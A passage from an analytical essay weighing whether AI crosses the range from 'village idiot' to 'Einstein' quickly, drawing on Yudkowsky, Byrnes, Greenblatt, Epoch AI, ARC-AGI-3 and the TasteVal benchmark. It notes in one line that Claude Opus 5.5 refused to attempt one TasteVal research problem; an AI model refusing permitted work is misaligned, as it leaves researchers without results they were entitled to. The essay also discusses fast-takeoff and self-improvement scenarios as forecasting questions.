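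Compared with that, ten years is negligible, but so is the whole history of computing. A standard that counts a ten-year crossing as sudden would also count the 49 years that chess programs took. Shlegeris answered that ten years is short on a cosmic scale but that Yudkowsky had been making a far stronger claim. The 2008 definition of "fast" supports Shlegeris, since it explicitly excludes years. Another participant thought that people often talk past each other here because how sudden growth looks depends on the time span one chooses. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that any process is continuous "if you zoom in close enough".

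Another commenter thought the verdict was premature. He wrote that the best available language model barely reasoned until December 2024, and that two systems won Olympiad gold eight months later. He thought the drawing would have aged very well if AI reached Einstein's level within a couple of years. His first date was slightly late, since OpenAI's o1-preview was already solving more of the AIME than a typical entrant in September 2024. His forecast did well in mathematics, where AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis fifteen months after he wrote. The proof came thirty months after GPT-4o, which did poorly on the AIME.

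Thirty months is a short time for such a large improvement, and most experts in 2020 would not have predicted it, but it is still thirty times as long as the month in the chapter. The comparison also uses the subject in which language models improved fastest, and that subject alone can't support a claim about general intelligence.

### Small differences between models

One commenter defended the engineering reading by comparing language models. The leading models in 2025 had roughly the same architecture and kind of training. GPT-5 was much better than Meta's Llama 4 because of various refinements, which resemble the "engine tweaks" that Yudkowsky thought separated Einstein from the village idiot. A small open model with about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, would correspond to the chimpanzee. The commenter thought Robin Hanson, who expected many specialised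 systems, would have been surprised in 2008 to learn how similar and unspecialised the models would be.

The point about Hanson is fair, and the first half of the comparison matches the essay, but the chimpanzee does not fit. In the essay, the chimpanzee is far from both men in design, while a small language model is usually built much like a large one and differs mainly in size and training. The comparison therefore describes three models that are similar in design but far apart in ability, which differs from Yudkowsky's picture.

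Small refinements can also be hard to find. Meta knew the general recipe and had plenty of money, yet Llama 4 was much weaker than GPT-5. Llama 4 is not much like Katja Grace's broken rocket car, which an engineer can fix in an afternoon.

The 2023 discussion of the essay contains a case more favourable to the claim. One participant had expected a program like GPT either to fail completely or to be superintelligent, and was baffled by one that worked but was rather lame. He guessed that the missing insight might be trivial, perhaps a prompt asking the model to reflect on its own words, and that the village idiot would then not be so far from Einstein after all. Seventeen months later OpenAI introduced o1, which had learned to check and revise its reasoning. This modest change to the design greatly improved the model's performance in mathematics, though it took much extra training and not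 just a clever prompt.

Another participant in that discussion explained why progress might slow near human level even if each separate skill has a narrow range. A machine's strongest skills determine how well it does at a complex task while it is far below people, but its weakest skills do once it is about level with them. Chess programs could outcalculate any human in short tactical exchanges long before their strategic judgement was good enough to make them the better players overall. If this is right, the drawing could be accurate for each skill and still mislead about overall ability. The participant also concluded that a fast takeoff is more likely from a machine built like a human mind than from a very alien one, because a humanlike machine would be weak in the same areas as people.

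The defender who compared GPT-5 with Llama 4 also predicted, based on the essay, that the chips, energy, time and code that went into the best models of 2025 would be enough to train and run a superintelligence, without help from superhuman engineers. Yudkowsky's remarks about how badly the brain uses its neurons point in that direction, but he didn't write anything about the resources a machine would need. The defender's evidence was that developers could train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources a few years later, but that doesn't show how much more ability they could get from the original amount of resources.

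Some former believers gave up more than Yudkowsky did. One said it had always been wrong to infer a quick crossing from the similarity of human brains, because human performance varies so widely, and that he had failed to notice this. Others, including the researcher Thane Ruthenis, still accepted the drawing of a narrow human range and attributed the delay to the way language models learn from human text. Ruthenis said Yudkowsky had given roughly the same explanation on X.

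### From a narrow range to an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, with a large body of supporting material online. One page on the book's website, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, answers its title question with "Probably". Its argument goes back to the nuclear pile in Yudkowsky's early chapter, where a little more uranium was enough to start a runaway reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect, and think the difference between chimpanzees and humans shows at least one such effect in intelligence. The argument no longer depends on the village idiot having nearly the same intelligence as Einstein.

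Their evidence is that human and chimpanzee brains look very similar inside. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. In 2008 Yudkowsky had used nearly the same list to place Einstein next to the village idiot and far from the chimpanzee. The newer argument is better biology, but in making it they concede an objection that a reader raised at the time about the mouse, that shared parts are no evidence of nearly equal ability.

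The growth of language models poses a separate problem for the threshold argument. A note on the same page gives GPT-2 about 1.5 billion parameters and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, a growth of about 1,200 times in four years. That equals five or six successive increases of 3.5 times, the increase from chimpanzee to human brains, and none of them produced a machine that far surpassed people. A defender can answer that all this growth may have happened below the threshold, since one commenter very roughly estimated that language models were still ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. Parameters also aren't brain cells, and nobody knows how to convert between them.

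Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the threshold is. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take an entirely new architecture and a decade of research. They suggest that better long-term memory, or the ability to keep learning, could be the missing piece that makes everything else "click". This is more candid than a forecast of weeks or hours but much harder to test, because it is compatible with both ten more years of steady progress and a sudden jump next month.

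They still expect rapid progress, but at a different stage. They write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to go the rest of the way. They therefore advise against waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, because there may be little time left by then. They think it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed, but say their case for danger doesn't require it.

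### Shallow machines and the example of Go

*The Shallowness of Current AIs*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It site, bears on the word "apparently" in Yudkowsky's concession. It lists failures that an ordinary person would avoid. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game. Models that work with pictures had trouble reading clock faces and calendars that most ten-year-olds can read. When an old riddle about a doctor was reworded so that the answer was obvious, models still gave the answer to the original riddle. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast these failures with Olympiad gold medals and conclude that human strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to what will be hard for AI.

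They wrote that it was unclear how long the shallowness would last. Much of it had gone by November 2026, when the best models seldom failed very simple questions on a single try. While it lasted, it was a reason to doubt that these models had reached the village idiot's level. But the same doubt counts against treating GPT-4o or o1 as the start of the crossing, since it also applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out after both.

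MIRI still makes the claim about speed for narrower systems. *The Problem*, its summary of the case for concern about AI, says that in board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. It says that in Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. That is roughly true of AlphaGo's matches, but it covers only the last part of AI's progress in Go.

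The book's own material suggests that the crossing took years even in Go. In 2022 researchers discovered that they could beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world, with a predictable series of moves that exploited a blind spot. KataGo blundered in ways that amateurs would not, and two years later engineers still could not make it robust against such attacks. People who knew the trick could still win, though other players would have had no chance. The "Kasparov Window" that Yudkowsky described in 2016 was therefore still open in Go in late 2024, more than eight years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

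## Did learning from human text hold models near human level?

Thane Ruthenis and, by his account, Yudkowsky blamed the slow crossing of the human range on the human-written text that language models learn from. Within months, pretraining turns a network with random settings into a model that writes much as people do. Developers can scrape enough text from the internet to teach a model to imitate a dull human, but text that would teach it to imitate a brilliant one is scarce, so further progress depends on better data or slower methods. Ruthenis counted reinforcement learning among the slower methods and thought it "strictly worse" than pretraining, both in how general its results are and in how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power.

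If he is right, the years that AI has spent near human level reflect the supply of good text, and the village idiot may still be very close to Einstein. Ruthenis therefore called the failure to foresee this "fairly minor". It is minor for the engineering reading, which is about how minds are built, but not for the time reading, because anyone who planned for AI to cross the human range in weeks was wrong by years, whatever the cause.

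### Predicting text is not averaging its authors

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model gives each word the probability with which it occurs in that context, so the model is not an average of the people who wrote its training text.

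Suppose half the people who answer a certain kind of sum online are careful and get it right 99% of the time, while the other half get it right 50% of the time. With no clue about the author, a model should assign the right answer a probability of 74.5%. If the preceding sentences show that the author is careful, it should assign 99%. A model that predicts well must therefore be able to match the best writers it can recognise.

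Yudkowsky went further in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting internet text can take more intelligence than even its smartest author had, because authors often write down things they didn't have to work out. Scientists copy the numbers in a results section from their instruments, but a model has to predict those numbers from the description of the experiment. His extreme example was a list of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash is a scrambled code that a computer can quickly produce from a text but can't practically reverse. Anyone can post such a list, but a model that predicted the originals would have to reverse the hashes.

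He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking as people do. Another writer made the related point that the same kind of network, trained on weather station readings, server logs or DNA sequences, would reach an accuracy unrelated to how well people predict such data.

So human text sets no ceiling in principle. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what a perfect predictor would need, and real models are far from perfect. One reply was that his conclusion holds in the limit, but AI might transform the world long before it gets there. Until then, a model might do most of its useful thinking by writing out the steps a person would write, and the quality of those human steps would then matter a great deal.

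### How human text could still slow progress

The training loss counts every word equally, and leading scientists wrote very few of them. Suppose one word in 10,000 is so hard that only a leading scientist could predict it. If a model raises the probability it gives to such words from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by about 0.0004 (log 50 / 10,000). Raising the probability of every other word by a relative 0.04% or so would reduce the loss by the same amount, and training usually finds that small general improvement more easily.

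Gu reports in *More learning, less data* that more and more pretraining researchers believe larger datasets are bringing diminishing returns. He adds that developers are running out of new sources of text.

Around the end of 2024, some observers thought they already saw a plateau. DeepSeek had reportedly spent $5.5 million training a model roughly as good as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost $100 million. It seemed an odd coincidence that such different budgets would produce similar models if pretraining had no natural stopping point. Others replied that the costs would differ by a factor of about three if both models were trained on the same hardware and used computing power as efficiently as possible. There was also a selection effect, since few people had discussed DeepSeek's earlier, weaker models.

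The same exchange included a simpler possible explanation for the apparent plateau. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, but by late 2024 the largest training runs used only about five times as much as GPT-4. Progress would have looked slower after GPT-4 even if geniuses had written all the training text.

Imitation also can't be the general reason machines cross the human range slowly, because chess programs crossed it slowly too, and they relied mainly on search rather than on copying human players.

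### Greenblatt's objection and Ruthenis's answer

Ryan Greenblatt objected that there was no slowdown to explain. If pretraining had quickly lifted models to human level and then stalled, progress should have slowed after GPT-4. METR's time horizons show no such slowdown, and he thought they had grown somewhat faster since GPT-4. He granted that pretraining had recently brought lower returns, but he claimed more broadly that performance on the relevant measures rises by about the same amount each time developers multiply their computing power by a given factor, as long as they use it well.

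Ruthenis replied that Greenblatt was using the wrong measure, because the claim was about what happens within a single training run. A run takes a model from random settings to roughly human level in months without new inventions along the way, he argued, while going beyond that level takes new research by people, one advance at a time. The old forecast of a sudden takeoff assumed a method that would carry a system from nothing to human level and on to superintelligence in one continuous run. He also half remembered that a model's loss curve flattens in an S-shape during training, which would have supported his argument, but he looked it up and withdrew the point.

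A third participant thought the two men agreed about the growth rate and differed only over the time span on which to judge it. They still disagree, though, about whether progress past human level needs new ideas or just more of the same training. AlphaGo Zero went from random to superhuman play in one run, which is what Ruthenis had in mind. Language models have not done so, which supports him. But OpenAI's gains in programming between o1 and o3 came mostly from more reinforcement learning, which fits Greenblatt's picture of steady returns on computing power much better than it fits a series of separate human inventions.

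### Faster progress where models learn by trial

Reinforcement learning can test the imitation explanation because it rewards a model for correct answers whether or not any person wrote them. If learning from human text was slowing progress, progress should have sped up where developers could use this method.

Progress sped up on most measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to early results and compares how well they predict later ones. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. These three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming.

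The fourth measure was WeirdML, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change.

The dates fit the reasoning explanation less well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI placed the acceleration of its index in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the acceleration of METR's time horizons in October 2024. A reader who examined METR's data found that the faster trend began in February or March 2024, and that several models without long reasoning were already on it. Either something other than reasoning contributed, or some of the acceleration is an artefact of changing benchmarks, as Lewis suspects.

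These results support half of Ruthenis's explanation. Models surpassed the people whose writing they learned from where a computer could check the answers, and in research mathematics they have surpassed even the best people. In work that is harder to check, such as designing useful experiments, they are still within the human range. But Ruthenis expected progress through reinforcement learning to be slow. In mathematics, it took models from below a typical school contestant to beyond the best mathematicians in little more than two years, so progress through the human range has been slow where developers could not apply reinforcement learning well.

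### Separating the two kinds of training

Reasoning models came with both heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the trends can't show how much each contributed. Researchers have separated the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning in small models whose training data they controlled completely.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games. They then showed the models examples of reasoning written out as possible continuations. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model played every move of the solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

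In these experiments, the better a model had predicted human games, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, and was strongest with the most reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more human games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. One would expect the opposite if learning from people and learning by trial were alternatives.

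On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. The models still struggled to find continuations more than five moves deep. Shen and colleagues found a similar link between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

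In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied when reinforcement learning adds new ability and when it only makes existing ability more reliable. They pretrained a model on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic steps, then measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a problem succeeded, which shows whether the model can solve it at all. Reinforcement learning never raised this figure on problems of up to 10 steps, but it made the model more likely to succeed on its first try.

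The model did gain new ability on longer problems, provided that it practised on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which it could solve occasionally. The researchers call this range its "edge of competence". This practice also improved its results on problems of 15 to 20 steps, where it had almost always failed. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

Pretraining also had to supply the basic skills. The researchers wrote some problems about an unfamiliar subject, for example by putting the same arithmetic in a different setting. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to that subject, even on 20-step problems, when simple problems about it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

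This suggests that human text plays a more limited role than Ruthenis thought. The text determines where a model starts and which skills it can build on. After that, each gain brings slightly harder problems within reach, so the model can surpass the people who wrote the text if developers have checkable problems at every level of difficulty. The evidence comes from very small models, the largest with a billion parameters. Researchers can't run the same experiment on a leading model because nobody controls its training data that closely.

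### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another participant in the 2025 discussion offered a different defense of the drawing, but was not confident in it. They suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a great deal of knowledge can make up for mediocre intelligence. Language models know an enormous amount, including many methods for solving problems, and this could hide how limited their intelligence is. On this view, performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence, so a machine that improves mainly by learning more would move slowly through the human range, even if small differences between brains separate a dull person from a genius.

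The participant proposed measuring how much data a system needs to learn a new concept or to reach a given standard at a task. They also wondered whether intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems, which would leave nothing separate to measure.

Over a lifetime, people need far less data than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process, between birth and adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, but his figures give a ratio of roughly 50,000 to several hundred thousand.

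Patel finds a similar gap between an educated person and a pretrained model when each learns one more skill. He says developers use hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, and that a model may attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. Reinforcement learning needs these experts too, because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Patel also notes that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. He takes this as a sign that progress comes mostly from data, since rivals can collect a public model's answers but can't see how its developers trained it.

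One reply is that the human brain is simply bigger. It has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and larger models need less text to reach the same loss. Patel answers with the standard formula for pretraining loss:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fitted to experiments, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When developers divide their computing power between size and text most efficiently, the size term, *A*/*N*^α, is β/α, or about 0.82, times the text term, *B*/*D*^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a text term 1.82 times as large, which takes about 8.5 times less text (1.82^(1/0.28)). That explains little of the 50,000-fold gap. One reader objected that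 people would do far worse than models at predicting the next word, so equal loss is a poor definition of equal ability.

Critics of the lifetime comparison also point out that an adult who learns something new already knows a great deal about the world. Dubey and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simple video game about climbing ladders and avoiding hazards. When they disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Programs can also learn from little experience in some settings. EfficientZero V2, which starts with no knowledge of the game, beats the standard human score on a typical Atari game after the equivalent of about two hours' play. It still does badly at games where rewards are rare and exploring takes common sense.

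The fairest current test gives people and models the same unfamiliar task and measures how much experience each needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) was designed for this, with games that use no language and require no specialist knowledge. Human testers received the same information as the models, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder explains that the scoring squares a model's efficiency relative to people, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit.

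OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and up to 99.9% on the one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the adapted setup, the model took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The human data came from about 500 members of the public, and the median for each level excluded people who didn't finish it.

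Patel's essay appeared in June 2026, and by September a model could work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from less experience than an ordinary person needs. This is a serious problem for the idea that models' knowledge was hiding poor learning. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI. The result also doesn't show how much data a model needs to learn a profession, where Patel's evidence about hundreds of experts for each skill still applies.

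Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could complete the games. Instead, the leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to play about as efficiently as a person once they understood it.

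## Have AI systems reached the general ability that the scale describes?

One possible reply is that all the evidence from language models is irrelevant. The scale ranks minds that have general intelligence, as the village idiot and Einstein both fully do. If language models lack it, they have never been between the two on the scale, however well they write essays or solve puzzles. The years since GPT-3 would then be no evidence of how long it takes to cross the human range, because no machine would have begun to cross it.

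The reply fits Yudkowsky's early texts, which are about the ability that lets people take on almost any kind of work. He no longer holds this position, since he suggested in 2025 that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level in 2024. The reply's clearest defenders are Steven Byrnes and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who both think language models lack something essential but disagree about what.

### Byrnes and the simple core

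Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* he offers the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as proof that it exists. He describes the cortex as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Humans later invented farming, science and rockets with no further modification to that design.

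People can also learn new work without anyone redesigning them. Someone who wants to try industrial design can work it out, and someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours. Byrnes expects an AI with the core to learn like this, so that a single design could do every job. Developers who want a language model to do a new job usually have to collect data and train it.

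He expects a quick crossing because of this difference. Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which brings them to a human level early but leaves them without a clear way to improve further. An AI with the core would have to develop all its abilities itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did starting from random moves. Any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would already have kept it from learning language or doing useful work, so most of the difficulty would be over before anyone noticed the AI. Developers could then make it larger and faster, strengthen its curiosity and let many copies pool what they had learned.

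Byrnes guesses that getting from an AI that first looks relevant to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027*, which relies on steadily improving language models, has the same progress taking millions of person-years. He expects it to take two calendar years at most, starting when the new type of AI still looks irrelevant. He doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both relevance and superintelligence in the same week. The computing power might amount to one gaming graphics card. Because this progress starts below the village idiot and ends far beyond Einstein, getting from the village idiot to Einstein would take even less time.

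Byrnes therefore also expects a short crossing time, but for a different reason from Yudkowsky's, since the AI Byrnes describes would not need to improve its own design. He thinks an AI good enough at research to improve its own design would already be past the decisive stage.

Byrnes also considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, that developers could use size, speed and copying early on to make up for an AI's weaknesses, which would make progress gradual. He replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be. This is weak evidence that none exists, because believers in a quick crossing have missed such a bottleneck before. Yudkowsky, for example, had not expected AI to linger near human level as it did with GPT-4.

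### Benson-Tilsen and original ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many separate algorithmic ideas, so he doesn't expect what AI systems still lack to be simple. Evolution found these ideas through an enormous search that tested each brain design by how capable a mind grew from it. Human researchers have found only a few, and he has a low opinion of those.

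He questions whether language models do anything like what made humanity powerful. He calls an idea "originary" for a person who arrives at it independently, even if others had it before. He believes that children do most of their learning this way. They work out what a chair is largely for themselves, then attach the word "chair" to the concept. He says models don't do this, and he thinks people who ask whether AGI is near are really asking about this ability.

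His evidence was that models did badly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people and made poor use of what they had learned. A person who had memorised as much as a model could do a great deal that the model can't. Demski agreed that all of this was true of the models of the time. When he asked one about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, it was as good as an interactive textbook, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way.

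Demski still expected rapid progress. He first argued that models had gone from writing at an elementary-school level in 2018 to a graduate-school level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at about human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be no coincidence, since the models' data comes from humans, and Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. He then argued that developers had already found ways past that limit and could keep finding them. He compared AI research to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, in which missing a problem only causes delay.

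### Reasons to doubt the core

Byrnes's list of inventions raises a difficulty for his view. Modern humans have existed for 200,000 to 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. If the brain's algorithm were enough, people with the same brains would presumably have invented farming much sooner. Hanson's view that humans gained their power by passing on culture explains the delay better. Children copy their language, arithmetic and most of what they know about the world from other people. If this copying is the main source of human power, a model that has absorbed most of what people have written already has a large part of that power.

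Byrnes has evidence that people don't learn only by copying. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not. Children therefore bring something to learning that language models lack, though it may be a specialised instinct for grammar. The evidence doesn't show that one general ability explains both grammar and rocket science.

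People's skills also transfer poorly. Decades of playing chess do not make someone a good chemist. In an online discussion of why models struggle with long projects, one participant argued that people who had done only varied eight-hour school projects would struggle with a year-long one at first but would probably work out how to do it. Another, who had taught philosophy to undergraduates, disagreed. He thought his students struggled with serious long projects partly because they had only ever written three-paragraph essays, and that people who do research projects well have usually done at least a few of similar length. Both accepted that people need only a few examples to become fairly good at something new. Poor transfer is therefore evidence against a ready-made skill that works everywhere, but much weaker evidence against a general ability to learn, which is what Byrnes has in mind.

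Even if models do lack something, supplying it may not take a new kind of AI. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures, suspected that the gap lay outside the cortex and that AGI would be a language model with some additions. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a similar case from the history of AI. It treats discoveries as branches of a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s to chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, and asks how far back AGI and today's models would share an ancestor. AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably modern deep learning too. Chatbots and step-by-step reasoning were both modifications of existing language models. If the missing ability arrives in the same way, it will arrive in systems that already outperform most people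 at many things, and there will be no identifiable village-idiot stage from which the crossing starts.

In reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little computing power would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a bigger group built powerful AI. He put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress at about 10% before AI can do all AI research, and at 20% before AI is wildly superhuman. He expected gradual progress because of how he had seen language models improve, because he thought developers would first reach a new ability by using a great deal of computing power, and because people tend to build a poor version of a technology before a good one.

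Greenblatt didn't think that events had refuted Byrnes, but he thought companies' huge investments in AI were evidence for gradual progress, by a factor of about two to one, because the gradual view predicts them and the sudden view doesn't. Evidence of that strength should lower someone's confidence in the sudden view from 50% to a third, but only from 90% to about 82%.

He could also imagine each tenfold increase in effective compute adding four to six standard deviations of ability when AGI arrives, instead of roughly one. An AI would then cross the human range in months, or maybe weeks.

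### Four definitions and four answers

In the 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that AI already has general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they think general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

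Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers and judge that the leading models have reached the lower two. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. The middle, expert tier includes Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any humans make.

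They also reject several common objections, including that models invent facts and lack a body. They reply that people have false memories too, and that nobody thought the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether photographs contained people, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. When language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often agreed, but the models were confident in cases where people withheld judgment because the evidence was limited.

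The pigeon example shows that one skill doesn't prove general ability, but Chen and his co-authors rely on many skills. Differences in process matter most when they predict failures, and some of the failures described in the reply have since become much rarer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said that models struggled with long tasks and that some of the open problems they had solved were merely obscure. By the autumn, models had a 50% chance of completing a week of software work, and they had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

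The disagreement is partly about what AGI means. A definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat as closer to the original idea is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, from 2007. It measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. No general method can calculate *K*, so nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a model. The definition also has no pass mark, so it can't be used to determine when AI reached the level of the village idiot.

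Some companies and economists instead define AGI as the ability to do a large share of economically useful human work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this weakens the idea. Byrnes sets a much harder test, saying that an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

| Definition | What it requires | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
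| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | The breadth and depth of an individual human | Qualifies, and its best mathematics arguably reaches the highest tier |
| Legg and Hutter | Success across a wide range of environments | Has more of it than a year earlier, but there is no pass mark |
| Economic | A large share of useful human work | Doubtful, since the best model matched freelancers on 41.3% of projects |
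| Byrnes | A $1 billion company, unaided | Nobody has reported one |

If Chen and his co-authors are right, AI has general ability and is crossing the human range slowly, which counts against the time reading. Defending that reading requires a definition of general ability closer to Byrnes's. But Byrnes uses the example of founding a billion-dollar company, which almost no one can do, to show what humans can do as a species, and the drawing ranks individuals. A test that fits the drawing would be whether a model can learn an ordinary job as an ordinary person does.

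### Choosing experiments

Researchers have also tried to measure abilities close to the disputed one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research taste, the ability to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They wrote eight new problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, and kept the details secret so that models could not learn the answers in training.

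The model under test takes the role of a researcher who can't write code. It describes an experiment, and a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs it, runs it and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their subject, then worked under the same limits with the same programming agent and no other AI help. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard for judging the models.

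The score compares the computing that each side needed to reach the same result:

multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. GPT-4 had scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human.

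The lead over humans is less certain than it sounds. The uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37 because results varied greatly between problems. There were only 24 experts for eight problems, so the best human on each problem was the best of about three, which is a low bar for "better than the best". Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one problem, but leaving it out for everyone barely changed the result.

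Progress also looks much slower when measured by the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing they used. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023 and shows no sign of speeding up, whereas the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models have become faster at reaching a good answer but have improved less at producing a better one.

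Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for original ideas by using another model to sort 540 of the final submissions into four groups, according to whether the method followed a known recipe, combined known parts, changed one of the parts or contained something new to the literature. None fell into the last group, and about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts contained nothing new either.

The human experts did no better, so this result isn't clear support for Benson-Tilsen. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, so the test can't show whether people have an ability that models lack.

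Each problem also came with a fast and accurate way to score a solution, which most real research doesn't have. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison with people is unfair to the model because the experts never attempted the harder version.

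In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### Inventing a method

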